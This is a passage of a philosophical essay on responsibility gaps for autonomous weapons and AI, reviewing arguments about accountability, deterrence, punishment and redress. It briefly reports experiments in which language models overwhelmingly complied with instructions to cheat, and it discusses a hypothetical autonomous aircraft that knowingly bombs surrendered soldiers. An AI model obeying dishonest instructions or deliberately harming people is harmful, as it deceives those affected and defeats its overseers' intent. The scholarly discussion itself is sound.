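Proportionality is also a loose standard even when somebody applies it. In a later article, Walzer objects that almost any number of unintended civilian deaths could plausibly pass as "not disproportionate" to an important target, and that only the victims and their families would complain. When an officer uses an autonomous weapon properly, no one intends the civilian deaths it causes, so a doctrine this permissive might excuse nearly all of them. This gives Sparrow's second argument some force. But the remedy is to have someone with both the duty and the information to judge an attack before it happens, and blaming someone afterwards would not provide that.

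### Whether a responsibility gap can be harmless

Königs concludes that responsibility gaps, if they exist, need not worry us much. Champagne (2025), in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, replies that no one can consistently accept that such gaps exist and deny that they are a problem. Calling something a calamity already implies that people suffered, so it would be contradictory to say that a calamity troubled nobody, though one could say this of a hurricane far out at sea. Champagne thinks "responsibility gap" likewise implies a problem, because responsibility is a good thing and a gap is a lack of it. Champagne points out that Matthias could just as well have called it "the responsibility problem", in which case Königs could not have said that it exists but is not a problem.

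Whether this succeeds depends on how a responsibility gap is defined. Da Silva defines a gap as a shortfall in the responsibility that seems due, so anyone who admits a gap admits that something at least seems amiss. Königs requires only that an autonomous system's autonomy leaves no one responsible for what it did. This does not imply that someone *ought* to be responsible, just as the fact that no one is responsible for a storm destroying a house does not imply that someone ought to be.

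Königs foresaw the objection and says in a footnote that if the definition itself made gaps problematic, he would simply claim that there are none. Champagne would count that as progress, since it would remove the contradiction, but we would still not know whether the absence of anyone to blame makes it wrong to send the weapon. Calling the absence a problem does not settle this, because "problem" can mean many things. Champagne says the responsibility gap is at least a problem in the way that the relation of mind to body is a problem for philosophers, and no one would ban a weapon for that reason. Champagne does not discuss Königs's treatment of *jus in bello*, so the objections to Sparrow's two arguments stand.

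Champagne has a better objection to Königs's assumption that gaps cannot arise when someone has been careless or malicious, because that person is then to blame. Champagne answers that if a machine is autonomous in the strict sense, its makers do not control what it does, and we cannot infer their negligence from the harm. He makes the same objection to Huzeyfe Demirtas, who is also untroubled by responsibility gaps and compares deploying an AI to shooting an arrow into a war zone. Demirtas holds that a soldier who took all reasonable precautions is not responsible if her arrow kills the wrong person. Champagne thinks this misses what is new about autonomous weapons, which can kill the wrong person without malfunctioning. He prefers a comparison with the revolver in the film *Who Framed Roger Rabbit*, whose bullets are cartoon cowboys who choose their own direction after the shot. Could we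 fairly hold a police officer responsible for where such a bullet went?

Perhaps we could not ask the shooter to answer for the bullet's direction, but we could certainly ask why she fired it in a crowded street. Champagne allows for this when he says we can refuse to release autonomous robots, or demand that the people who release them answer for them. In the film, the detective throws the gun away. That seems sensible, but his lack of control over the bullets is reason enough, whoever might be to blame for them.

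### Respect between persons

When Sparrow reworked his objection in 2016, he accepted that autonomous weapons might identify military targets reliably in some settings, such as anti-submarine warfare, where there are few civilian targets. He therefore looked for an objection that would hold even when they hit the right targets. Following Nagel, he argues that we must maintain an "interpersonal" relationship even with people we are trying to kill, which means recognising whatever makes them legitimate targets or protects them from attack. If we think of the robot as the killer, this relationship is missing, because in a sense no one decides whether the target lives or dies.

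If we instead think of the robot as a tool with which an officer kills, the relationship is between the officer and the victims. She does not know who they are, but neither does an officer who launches a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away. When someone lays a mine, the victim has not even been determined yet. Sparrow concludes that if respect is possible with these weapons, it is unclear why it should be impossible with a robot. This differs sharply from his 2007 remark that leaving the choice of victim to accident demonstrates a profound disrespect for human life, although he still notes that many people feel uneasy about mines and anonymous long-range killing.

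The more an army praises a machine's capacity for complex decisions, the harder it is to regard the machine as a tool that passes on an officer's intentions. Where there is a responsibility gap, Sparrow says, it is implausible that an officer who sends the machine into action is acknowledging the humanity of the people it kills. A gap would thus be a sign that the relationship between killer and victim has broken down. But he says his argument about responsibility is controversial, and he suspects that it relies on a more demanding idea of autonomy than the one he is now using. He needs another argument for some of the weapons then in development, which seemed likely to have no agency at all.

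Sparrow rests the argument from respect on convention. What counts as respectful treatment depends partly on shared understandings. People widely regard mutilating corpses as a war crime, for example, even though it causes the dead no suffering. Sparrow cites a survey that found strong hostility to letting robots kill, and he takes this to mean that most people feel that sending a robot to kill human beings expresses contempt for the value of their lives. He therefore supports a treaty that would class autonomous weapons as *mala in se*, or evil in themselves, but he concedes that relying on convention makes the case much weaker than critics of the weapons might like.

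Königs replies that if the weapons turned out to behave better than soldiers, we should try to overcome the convention. Sparrow's comparison with corpses partly answers this. He says societies can change their views on what counts as mutilation, but the duty to treat the dead with respect is much harder to revise. A survey cannot settle the open question of whether killing by robot merely departs from a convention, as changing a burial custom would, or violates the duty of respect itself, as leaving the dead for dogs would.

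In *Robots and Respect*, a reply to Sparrow's paper of the same name, Jenkins and Purves (2016) deny any real moral contrast between autonomous weapons and the weapons that armies already accept. They add that if sending soldiers would be permissible, and sending robots would kill fewer civilians, then sending the robots is consistent with respect as we ordinarily understand it. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins later remarked, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, that critics have struggled to explain why it should matter much whether a human or a machine kills a combatant. A missile fired by a robot causes the same wounds as one fired from a helicopter. *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons*, published by The Strategy Bridge, argues that this comparison misses the point, because the objection concerns what moral agents owe each other, not how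 horrible the death is. Sparrow answers that the officer's means of killing is the robot she launches, not the missile it fires, and that the robot can be a wrongful means even if its missiles are ordinary.

In his rejoinder to Jenkins and Purves, *Robots as "Evil Means"?* (2016), Sparrow considers the common view that a weapon is evil in itself when no one could use it discriminately. He says an obvious objection is that even anti-personnel mines can be used discriminately, when they defend a fixed installation and are laid in marked ground fenced off from civilians. An argument against a weapon based on respect avoids this difficulty because it does not depend on how often the weapon kills the wrong people.

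Sparrow's 2016 objection hardly depends on accountability, because it rests on whether the public finds it degrading for people to be killed by autonomous weapons. Suppose a general formally accepts responsibility for every autonomous weapon before it is launched, and afterwards must answer in open court, under threat of punishment, for every death it causes. This would meet Sparrow's 2007 requirement, but the 2016 objection could still stand because the public may find the deaths just as degrading. The objection would lapse if the public stopped finding such deaths degrading, even if no one could be held accountable for what the machines did.

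## The arguments from deterrence, punishment and redress

Sparrow's warning about war crimes that no one can prosecute is one of a different group of arguments, which appeal to the benefits of accountability. Accountability may make people who build and use dangerous machines more careful, it satisfies a widespread wish to see wrongdoers punished, and it gives victims someone to seek redress from. These arguments apply to cars and hospital software as much as to weapons.

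### Whether unaccountable people take less care

People take care partly to avoid three consequences that Königs lists: blame, a duty to pay for the damage, and punishment. The argument from deterrence is that if no one is responsible for what an autonomous system does, it would be unjust to impose any of these on anyone. Programmers, manufacturers and commanders could then be careless, or even cause harm on purpose, without fear of these consequences.

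Königs replies that responsibility gaps cannot arise where there is bad conduct to deter. He imagines an engineer who builds a highly autonomous vehicle that she can neither control nor predict once it sets off. She makes no effort to find out what might go wrong, and the vehicle injures some bystanders. Its autonomy does not excuse her, because she should have looked for the risks and reduced them. She would be even more clearly to blame if she had known that the risk was high. A gap can therefore arise only when everyone has taken due care and meant no harm, and then there is no bad conduct to deter. Königs adds that even if careless people were blameless, it might still be fair to make them pay, or to punish them as a deterrent.

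This answers the argument as Königs states it, in terms of the costs that people may *justly* face. But deterrence depends on the costs people expect to face. Suppose an officer skips every check before launching a weapon that sometimes kills the wrong people even when used carefully. If it kills the wrong people this time, the deaths will not reveal her negligence. She is to blame, but she may reasonably expect to get away with it.

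There is some evidence that people are punished less for bad outcomes when they delegate to machines. In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) had participants solve logic puzzles. Each participant then chose whether another player's pay would depend on their own score or on an agent's. The agent was either another participant or an algorithm programmed to do as well as the people in the room. The affected player could then raise or cut the decider's pay in response to the decision. The kind of agent made no difference when the outcome was good, but after a bad outcome, affected players treated people who had relied on the algorithm significantly better than those who had relied on a person. A difference in care cannot explain this leniency, because the algorithm was no worse than the human agents. The participants do not seem to have expected it, though, as they were not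 significantly more likely to delegate to the algorithm than to a person.

People may also behave worse when they delegate, whatever penalties they face. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which participants rolled a die ten times and earned more for reporting higher numbers. About 95 per cent were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, and about 75 per cent were honest when they had to give a machine an explicit rule for what to report. When they only had to set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", about 15 per cent chose full accuracy. Köbis and colleagues suggest that people find it easier to cheat when they do not have to spell it out, even to themselves.

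Someone who turns the dial to profit knows what she is asking for, so there is no responsibility gap here. The use of a machine also does not fully explain the cheating. When 390 participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, there was no clear sign that they asked for more cheating from machines than from people. But about half of the human agents refused instructions to cheat fully, although they stood to earn money by obeying, while the language models, which dated from 2023 and 2024, overwhelmingly complied. A commander who replaces soldiers with machines may therefore lose subordinates who would have refused a bad order.

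These findings make the worry about carelessness more credible, but they also change what the remedy should be. Establishing that someone could fairly be blamed for a harm would do little to prevent carelessness if nobody ever investigated the harm. Detailed records and inspections before launch would do more. Blame also gives a firm that already takes due care no reason to take more. A duty to pay for every injury would give it a reason, but people can owe compensation without being to blame.

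### The wish to punish

In everyday cases too, people want more than compensation. Danaher (2016), in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, starts from psychological evidence that people readily see an agent behind events and punish those who break a group's norms, even when they lose something by doing so. In experiments, they tend to base the punishment on what the offender deserves rather than on what would deter others. Some psychologists doubt that people are natural retributivists and explain punishment by its benefits to the group.

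As robots take on more work, they will cause more of the harms that provoke this reaction. In 2015, for instance, a robot killed a worker at a German car plant. But a robot lacks the mental capacities that would make it deserve punishment, and its makers will often not deserve it either. Danaher holds that retributive blame requires intention, recklessness or gross negligence. People will therefore look for someone who deserves punishment and find no one. He calls this the retribution gap.

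Danaher is not objecting to the use of robots, and he concedes that the gap need not trouble a strict retributivist. Retributivists think that people should be punished because they deserve it, so if no one deserves punishment for a death, no one is escaping the punishment they deserve. He worries about how people might act on a wish to punish someone when the law cannot satisfy it. They might lose trust in the courts and take revenge themselves, or they might find a scapegoat. After the Second World War, the Americans executed the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita for crimes his troops had committed in the Philippines, although communications had broken down and he allegedly did not know about them. Many people think he did not deserve to be executed.

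Manufacturers could also shift blame onto their robots through design. In studies that Danaher reviews, people blamed a robot more if it looked human and less if it explained what it was doing, so a firm that wanted to avoid blame would have a reason to build humanlike robots that don't explain their actions.

Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, tested how people assign responsibility in a case based on Sparrow's story. They recruited 398 people online and excluded those who failed an attention check, answered too fast or were not native speakers. This left 307 participants, with 103 in the United States, 87 in Japan and 117 in Germany. In the story, a general sends an aircraft to attack a factory, but its pilot bombs a column of surrendering soldiers instead. The pilot was an experienced human in half the versions and an AI system "fully capable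 of taking its own decisions" in the others. Each participant read one version and rated, from 1 to 7, how wrong the bombing was and how far the pilot (human or AI) and the general were causally and morally responsible for the deaths.

Participants thought the bombing about equally wrong in both versions. They held the human pilot more responsible than the AI, by 0.62 standard deviations in the United States, 0.80 in Japan and 1.22 in Germany. But contrary to what Sparrow had supposed, they did not find it absurd to hold the AI morally responsible. Its average rating was above the midpoint of the scale in the United States and Germany, and close to the midpoint in Japan. They also held the general more responsible when he had sent the AI than when he had sent the human, by between 0.58 and 0.73 standard deviations. The average for the general and the pilot (human or AI) together hardly differed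 between the versions, as if participants had a fixed amount of responsibility to assign and shifted some of it from the AI to the general.

Kneer and Christen take this to confirm Danaher's account of what people want, but it does so only in part, because they asked who was responsible, not whom participants wanted to punish. The results might even suggest that people will feel no gap, since participants readily found someone or something to hold responsible. However, holding the AI responsible looks like a mistake on almost any philosophical view, while holding the general responsible is a mistake only if Sparrow is right that the general did not control what the aircraft did.

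Kneer and Christen also describe their findings as consistent with those of Feier and colleagues, on the grounds that the general who sent the AI got less responsibility than a human pilot would have. The closer comparison is between delegating to a machine and delegating to a person, and on this the two experiments disagree. The general was held more responsible for relying on a machine than for relying on a person, whereas puzzle-solvers who relied on a machine were punished less than those who relied on a person. This may be because people judge a massacre differently from the loss of a few euros, or because they give less thought to a rating on a scale than to a fine. Either way, it is too early to conclude that people get less blame when they delegate to machines.

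The public's wish to punish may not deserve much weight, even if it turns out to be strong. Kraaijeveld (2019), in *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)*, argues that retributive intuitions cannot justify punishment for harm by a robot when there is no clear candidate for blame. He thinks we should take responsibility for these intuitions, as we should for our implicit biases. His argument seems right about punishment itself. But these intuitions can have bad effects even if they don't justify punishment, and a government that introduces driverless lorries has to deal with the anger of people whose relatives they kill.

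### Whether a machine's victim suffers a wrong

Suppose one of these lorries kills a cyclist. Before asking who owes her family redress, we need to know whether she suffered a wrong or only a misfortune. On the standard view, your right not to be run over corresponds to other people's duty not to run you over, and breaching the duty violates the right. Eggert points out that an autonomous vehicle has no duties in the ordinary sense, because it cannot understand other people's rights or restrain itself out of regard for them. She calls this Agency Without Duties. If every human involved also did what they should, no one breached a duty, so it seems that no one violated the cyclist's rights.

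We could accept this. On what Eggert calls the Bad Luck Approach, being hit by the lorry is morally like being struck by lightning or attacked by a shark. She objects that harming people who have a right not to be harmed should have serious moral consequences, such as a duty to compensate them. Someone who accepts the approach will deny that this applies here, so the objection is weak by itself. A better objection is that people put lorries on the road for the benefits, knowing that some of them will kill, whereas nobody causes lightning for gain. The cyclist bears part of the burden of a project that others chose.

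Another response is to give up the assumption that violating a right requires breaching a duty. In her later book *The Realm of Rights*, Thomson held that rights can be violated even where there is no moral agent. The lorry would then have violated the cyclist's rights, which would give her family a stronger claim to compensation than victims of mere bad luck have. But the view would also mean that a falling boulder or a charging tiger could violate rights. The philosopher Jeff McMahan objects that neither can, because no moral constraint applies to them. Eggert thinks that defending the idea for machines would probably require a new category of agent, one that can violate duties but cannot meaningfully fulfil them.

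The last response Eggert considers is to design machines that act *as though* they had duties. She calls it the Moral Room Approach, after John Searle's thought experiment about a person in a closed room who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without understanding the language. In the moral version, the rulebook supplies moral decisions. Eggert finds this unsatisfying because a machine following the rulebook would still lack the moral judgement that she thinks decisions about harm require.

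That may be a good reason not to let machines make such decisions, but it does not quite address the cyclist's case. The approach covers how the lorry should behave, but not what to say when it fails. If the lorry only ever acted as though it had a duty to the cyclist, then it did not actually wrong her by hitting her.

Thomson's example of the locked box offers a simpler answer than any of these, because the rescuers infringe your right, and so owe you something, without doing anything wrong. Similarly, a haulage firm that takes every precaution may still infringe the rights of the cyclist its lorry kills. The duty not to harm her belongs to the firm, so it does not matter whether lorries can have duties. Thomson would not let the rescuers kill you to save the child, but that case is different because they would be setting out to kill a particular person, whereas the firm imposes a small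 risk on everyone who uses the road. The answer requires us to count the death as a harm the firm did, and someone who thinks the lorry's decisions are truly its own may disagree.

### Who owes the victim what

The family may have a claim even then, since a duty to compensate does not require moral responsibility. Eggert thinks that even membership of a community can be the basis for such a duty. She compares cases in which the wrongdoer has died but the victims may still have a claim to compensation. If this is right, responsibility gaps may be a problem only for people concerned with punishment.

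The comparison is imperfect, because victims of a dead wrongdoer know that someone wronged them. But the law supports Eggert's conclusion. As Danaher explains, a claimant who sues for negligence must often show that the defendant could reasonably have foreseen the injury, which is hard if the machine learned its behaviour after leaving the factory. Legislators can drop that test, or set up an insurance fund that pays whoever is injured. He therefore thinks that gaps in compensation are much easier to close than gaps in retribution, which requires someone who deserves punishment.

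Eggert thinks that paying victims is not all that matters. Her Rectificatory Imperative rests on the view that rectifying wrongs is good in itself, not just for its effects. The Imperative counts against handing harmful decisions to machines to the extent that doing so makes some kinds of redress unavailable. She also thinks that a world is in better moral order when the duty to put things right falls on a responsible agent rather than on whoever can pay.

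The appeal of this is clear in ordinary cases of wrongdoing. If a drunk driver kills your brother, a cheque from the driver with an admission of guilt is worth more than the same sum from the state, partly because the driver acknowledges that he had no right to treat your brother's life so lightly. If instead the brakes failed although the driver had done everything he should, he may be deeply sorry, but he has no guilt to admit. If a responsibility gap opens only when everyone took due care, its victims are in the same position. Nobody owes them an admission of guilt, because nobody is guilty. The Rectificatory Imperative has more force if some of the harm is a real wrong and the machine has only made it impossible to tell who committed it.

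Eggert raises the objection that the Imperative resembles the sale of indulgences, by which medieval Christians could pay to reduce the punishment for their sins. Users of autonomous systems would be allowed to do harm now as long as they ensured that they could pay compensation later. She replies that the Imperative makes no harm more permissible. Its only claim is that, other things being equal, a world in which people can address such wrongs is better than one in which they cannot.

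This reply goes slightly too far. If accountability is a condition of using a machine, then meeting the condition can make an impermissible use permissible, provided that nothing else is wrong with it. The same can happen if the lack of redress is only a pro tanto reason against the use, since removing that reason may be enough to make the use permissible. Compulsory car insurance shows why this is harmless. Many countries forbid people to drive without insurance, and someone who buys it may then drive. Insurance helps to make it permissible to impose the ordinary risks of driving, but it doesn't permit careless driving, and an insured driver who hits someone through carelessness is as much to blame as an uninsured one would be. The objection would succeed only against someone who thought that compensation justified the injury.

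### Which goods need someone to blame

If a fund can pay the victims, a defender of the condition has to say what else is lost when there is no one to blame. Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, surveys philosophers' views on the purpose of holding people responsible. On these views, by blaming, people can teach others to notice moral reasons, tell a wrongdoer how the victim sees the act, protest against it, or mark a change in a relationship. Gogoshin reduces the benefits to two main ones. Holding people responsible prevents harm by encouraging responsible behaviour, and it gets people to meet the duties their wrongs create, such as apologising and making amends.

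Gogoshin thinks we overrate how well blame prevents harm and leads offenders to make amends. Blame can make people keen to avoid blame rather than harm, and it seems to make change harder for people with addictions. Many offenders are too poor or too damaged to make amends, and then face more blame for failing to.

Prevention may also work better without blame. Gogoshin takes an example from the philosopher Bruce Waller. In its early years, Toyota punished assembly-line workers for mistakes, so they hid small faults until these became large ones, and the cars were notoriously bad. The company later stopped blaming individuals, treated finding a fault as a contribution, and looked for causes in the system. By Waller's account, its cars became known for their quality, and errors in air traffic control fell dramatically after a similar change. For AI, Gogoshin proposes that everyone with a legitimate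 stake should share control before a system goes into use. They would need to know what it does and how often it fails, and they would consent only if it was needed and served the public interest.

The Toyota case is encouraging but does not transfer easily to an army. Toyota wanted to find its faults because customers could buy other cars. An army may prefer not to find out how many civilians its weapons kill, and those civilians have no say in whether it uses those weapons. Toyota also did not abolish accountability. A firm can promise its engineers that they will not lose their jobs for reporting a fault and still answer to the public for the faults it ignores. The example supports reducing blame inside an organisation while keeping the organisation answerable to outsiders.

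Other goods are harder to replace. No one can get remorse from a machine. Gogoshin replies that human wrongdoers often show no remorse either, and that we cannot demand it of them, whereas engineers can readily correct a faulty machine. But remorse can still be valuable when it is rare, and many victims care more about an apology than about the repair of whatever hurt them.

*Reactive Attitudes and AI-Agents* (2024) argues that when someone harms us, our resentment grows or fades as we learn about their motives and character, and that this helps us make sense of what happened. A widow may stop hating the driver who killed her husband when she learns that he swerved to miss a child. When a machine causes the harm, this process can break down. The victim then suffers a second harm because they cannot understand the first, which the paper calls a "hermeneutic" harm. Neither money nor fixing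 the software remedies it. But the paper argues that this can happen whether or not responsibility gaps are real. If so, finding a manager who is to blame may not help a widow understand why a self-driving car turned towards her husband. This is a reason to hesitate before letting machines decide whom to harm, but it gives only limited support to a demand for accountability.

### How far each argument goes

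If independent inspectors had to approve every launch of an autonomous weapon, and they made its users as careful as any threat of prosecution could, the argument from deterrence would give no reason to forbid the weapon, even if no one could be held accountable for its mistakes. The argument therefore gives only a pro tanto reason to require accountability. That reason is strong where carelessness benefits users and is hard to detect.

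The wish to punish gives the condition weaker support. Scapegoating and distrust of the courts are real harms, and they give governments some reason not to use machines whose victims will want someone punished when no one deserves it. But officials can explain why no one deserves punishment, and a rule that someone must always be blamed would sometimes lead to innocent people being punished, which is the injustice that Danaher fears.

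The argument from redress supports a strict but modest requirement. It seems wrong to expose people to a dangerous machine for others' benefit without arranging to compensate those it wrongly injures, at least where such arrangements are feasible. A no-fault fund would satisfy this requirement. There is only a pro tanto reason to demand that a responsible person also stand behind the payment, because the Rectificatory Imperative compares worlds that are otherwise equal.

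Even the modest requirement does not cover everyone whose death concerns Sparrow. A soldier who is a legitimate target has no claim to compensation for being attacked, so the argument from redress covers civilians and the soldiers who had laid down their arms, but not most of the people an autonomous weapon is meant to kill.

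## Whether the programmer, the commander or the machine can be held accountable

Even if the Accountability Condition is correct, it rules out a weapon only when nobody can be held accountable for the harm the weapon does. Sparrow argues by elimination that nobody can be, in what other writers call his trilemma. He concludes that we could not fairly hold the programmer, the commanding officer or the machine responsible for bombing the surrendering soldiers. He ties responsibility to blame and punishment, so finding someone who owes only an explanation or compensation would not refute him.

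Sparrow bases the trilemma on the claim that when an agent acts autonomously, its actions come from its own ends and no one else can be responsible for them. This is too strong, because a gangster who hires a killer is responsible for the murder even though the killer acts autonomously and is also responsible. Schieman makes a similar point about armies in *The Soldier's Share*. Soldiers fight for the ends of a political community and share responsibility with the officers who direct them, so on Sparrow's account no soldier has ever acted autonomously. But Sparrow needs only the weaker claim that a machine's independence may leave the people who launched it with too little control to deserve blame for what it does.

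### Warnings, learning and carelessness

Sparrow thinks that if an autonomous aircraft bombs people its programmers meant it to spare, it would be fair to blame the programmers only if they were negligent. They may have warned the army that the aircraft sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case the people who send it into battle anyway take on the responsibility. And if the aircraft learns from experience, it may make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged, so blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

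A warning about an autonomous aircraft shifts responsibility from its designers to the army only if the army can act on it. Suppose the designers report that the aircraft mistakes ambulances for troop carriers in heavy rain. An officer who launches it in heavy rain anyway is responsible if it attacks an ambulance. If the designers say only that it may attack unintended targets, she can't tell when to keep it on the ground, and the designers are still at fault if they could easily have found out more.

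The comparison with parents is also doubtful. Parents cannot stop a grown child from learning, but *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2017), a reply to Sparrow, points out that the programmer controls when and how a weapon learns. She could end its training before delivery, so that the army fights with the same version it tested. If she lets it go on learning in battle, we can ask her why. A system that has stopped learning can still react to a new situation in a way nobody foresaw, but whether she tested it thoroughly enough is then an ordinary question of negligence.

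Königs concludes from his example of the negligent engineer that a responsibility gap can arise only when the harm is not due to anyone's carelessness or malice. (He makes her the only designer and operator of her vehicle, to set aside harms spread over many people.) He calls this the plausibility constraint and uses it to challenge people who believe in gaps. If they reject the constraint, they must say that a machine's autonomy excuses even reckless people, which is extremely implausible. If they accept it, they must identify something a person could do that would be blameworthy if a conventional machine caused the harm, but is blameless because the machine was autonomous. Königs thinks nobody has done this, and that until somebody does, there is little reason to believe in gaps.

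One could answer, as Danaher does, that mere negligence never deserves retributive blame. Königs replies that negligent people would then escape such blame whatever machine they used, so the machine's autonomy would not be the reason they escape it.

His question assumes, though, that autonomy must excuse something a human did, when it may instead remove the human who would have done it. Suppose two officers are equally careful, and one sends a pilot with a spotless record while the other sends an autonomous aircraft that has performed just as well in every test. Both the pilot and the aircraft knowingly bomb soldiers who have surrendered. Neither officer is to blame. The pilot can be put on trial. Although the aircraft's autonomy excuses no one's conduct, no one can be tried for its attack, because it has replaced the person who would have committed the crime.

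Königs dislikes defining gaps by comparison with a human in this way, because whether the human would have been responsible depends on details that the definition leaves open. The objection is fair when the machine makes a mistake, since a pilot who bombed the soldiers because smoke hid their white flags might have a complete excuse. But Sparrow gives the details of his case, and they leave the pilot no excuse. The comparison therefore meets the challenge, but it implies that gaps are much rarer than people often suppose, because they arise only when the machine does something that would be a crime, or at least a culpable wrong, if a person did it.

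### Whether pressing the start button is control

Armies prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible, and Sparrow thinks this is reasonable if the weapon is merely unpredictable. An officer who orders long-range artillery fire accepts the risk that some shells will land off target, and she remains responsible for the decision to fire if they do. But he thinks it is peculiar to treat weapons this way when armies advertise them as smart. If autonomy were only unpredictability, a more autonomous weapon would be less reliable at hitting the right target, but armies expect the opposite. Unlike a shell, an autonomous weapon chooses its own targets, and the officer's orders influence that choice without determining it. Sparrow concludes that, at some level of autonomy, it becomes unfair to blame her for deaths that result from decisions she did not control.

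An obvious reply is that she did control whether to press the start button. Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, develops a reply of this kind with an explicit definition. On his account, a person has control over whether an outcome occurs if:

- there is an order she can give;
- if she gave it, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations;
- if she did not give it, the outcome would not occur in any relevantly similar situation.

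An officer who orders a reliable weapon to bomb a particular compound at a set time controls whether the bombing happens, even though a machine carries it out. If she instead orders it to patrol a large region and attack legitimate targets, and then has no contact with it, she does not control which targets it attacks. When it destroys a truck, she had no control over the destruction of that truck, because in similar situations the weapon would have attacked something else or nothing. But she did control whether the weapon might bomb some targets, since it would bomb none without her order. Himmelreich calls this more general result a probabilistic outcome, and he argues that control over it satisfies the requirement that responsibility involves control.

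He supports this with two cases. In the first, a killer has two victims at his mercy and starts a machine that kills one of them at random. Nobody would excuse him because he did not control which one died. In the second, a mountain rescue commander orders rangers to save an injured climber, knowing the attempt is dangerous, and both the climber and a ranger die. The commander hoped everyone would survive and may not be to blame, but must still answer for taking the risk.

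Himmelreich accepts that the officer is responsible for taking the risk and not, strictly, for the destruction of the truck, a consequence many people will find odd. Some philosophers would avoid it by arguing that we can be responsible for results that depend partly on luck. Others trace responsibility back to an earlier choice, as when we blame a drunk driver for a crash he could no longer prevent, because he chose to drink.

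A bigger difficulty is that the officer controls very little. Himmelreich describes the probabilistic outcome as one in which she deploys the weapon and "some target is bombed or no target is bombed". One of these must be true, so controlling the outcome is the same as controlling the deployment, and Sparrow never denied that she could do that. The killer with the random machine controls a much worse outcome, because he can be certain that one of his victims will die.

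The two cases become more alike as the number of attacks grows. Suppose a weapon hits the wrong people once in every 1,000 attacks, each error is independent, and an officer orders a campaign of 5,000 attacks. The probability of no errors is 0.999 to the power of 5,000, or less than 1 per cent. She does not know whom the weapon will wrongly kill, but she can be almost as sure as the killer that it will kill someone. Whether she is to blame depends on whether the campaign justifies those deaths.

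Himmelreich also argues that an officer can foresee mistakes, because armies will test these weapons and tell commanders how often they fail. He thinks the same reasoning applies if a weapon kills people it has identified as illegitimate targets, because the officer took that risk too. This is less convincing, since tests may show how often a weapon mistakes a tractor for a tank but may give her no idea how likely it is to take revenge. In any case, he defends only the view that she is answerable, and leaves open when she is also to blame. He has shown that she cannot avoid questions by pointing to the weapon's independence, but not whether we could fairly punish her, which is what Sparrow wanted to know.

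### The weapon as a tool

Schieman thinks we could sometimes hold someone accountable. He regards autonomous weapons as sophisticated tools without moral understanding, and argues that armies already know how to assign responsibility for such tools. His example is Captor, a mine that the US Navy introduced in the late 1970s. Aircraft dropped it into the sea, where it listened for a Soviet submarine and then launched a torpedo. Captor could not judge whether a war was going on or whether sinking the submarine was necessary. Commanders had to make those judgements and decide where and when to lay the mine to put as few civilian ships as possible at risk. Officers can restrict newer weapons in the same ways, by area, time, type of target and phase of the operation.

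On this view, an officer can be to blame even if she does not know that her weapon is about to go wrong. International law holds commanders responsible for crimes they should have known their troops would commit, a standard named after the trial of General Yamashita. Schieman illustrates the moral idea with Steven Green, an American soldier in Iraq who took part in the rape and murder of a fourteen-year-old girl and killed her parents and younger sister. Green had already told a psychiatrist and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill Iraqis. Schieman thinks Green's officers were to blame for keeping him on duty with a weapon, though their failures do not reduce his guilt. He thinks an officer should be just as alert to the limits of a machine that has no moral understanding. He replies "so much the worse for fairness" to the complaint that this is unfair to commanders.

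But Green's officers had repeated warnings, and an officer whose weapon has passed every test may have none. Punishing her could make her a scapegoat, as Yamashita may have been. The doctrine of command responsibility also fits machines badly, because it makes superiors answer for breaches by their subordinates, and a tool cannot commit a breach. If the weapon is only a tool, it would be simpler to charge the officer with misusing it. The doctrine also requires superiors to have had effective control over their subordinates, and *Why command responsibility may not be a solution* (2023) examines the case law to see whether commanders could have such control over machines.

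Schieman and Königs both look for fault in the people around the machine, as the Fault View does. Eggert worries that this view understates the machine's independence. If a man drops a loaded pistol and it goes off and kills a passer-by, he has killed her through negligence. If he leaves the pistol on a park bench and a stranger picks it up and shoots her, he is still at fault, but the stranger committed the murder. The Fault View treats an autonomous weapon like the dropped pistol. If the weapon is more like the stranger, the careless officer bears only part of the blame that the killing seems to call for, and no one bears the rest.

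Captor clearly resembles the pistol, but the aircraft in Sparrow's story resembles the stranger, because it knows that the soldiers have surrendered and has its own reasons for killing them.

### Punishing the machine

Perhaps we should put the aircraft on trial, as we would the stranger. Sparrow thinks it makes sense to hold a machine responsible only if we can imagine punishing it. We could do things to it that look like punishment, such as docking its wages if it earned any, restraining it, giving shocks to the electrodes through which it senses damage, or destroying it. But he assumes that punishment must make the offender suffer, as he thinks the most plausible theories require, and that the suffering must matter to us morally. A victim's relative would not be satisfied to hear that the robot's gears were grinding for lack of oil, or that it had been unable to play chess online. We would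 also have to feel, if we found out that the robot was innocent, that we had seriously wronged it and owed it compensation.

Sparrow believes that machines will never meet this standard. If one did, it would be a moral person, and we would have to care about its death as much as a human soldier's. Sending a machine to war in a soldier's place therefore avoids putting a moral person at risk only if we cannot punish the machine.

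The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that robots could deserve blame without being owed what we owe soldiers. It imagines robots with "machine guilt", an internal state that represents having done wrong, and how badly, and makes the robot revise its view of similar situations. These robots would feel no pain and have no projects beyond their work, so we would not have the obligations to them that we have to soldiers. Within their own field, they would still recognise moral considerations and respond to criticism by acknowledging fault and changing. The essay holds that someone deserves blame when blame can serve its purposes with them, such as telling a wrongdoer that the act was wrong and getting them to admit it, so these robots could deserve blame.

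Punishment in the strict sense must harm the offender, so the essay uses "punishment*" for disabling or destroying a robot in a way that condemns what it did. If punishing people deters crime, restores trust, expresses condemnation and teaches others, punishing* robots could do the same without causing pain. If we hurt human offenders because guilt helps them reform, we don't need to hurt a robot that can reform without pain. According to the essay, a desire to hurt offenders because we enjoy it deserves no weight.

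People might well accept holding a machine accountable. The Gradient describes an experiment in which a robot called Robovie judged a search game and wrongly told players that they had found too few items to win. Many argued with it, and 65 per cent of players later held it accountable to some degree, whereas none held a vending machine accountable. But the experimenters were secretly operating Robovie, so the result shows that people will blame a robot even when a person is controlling it.

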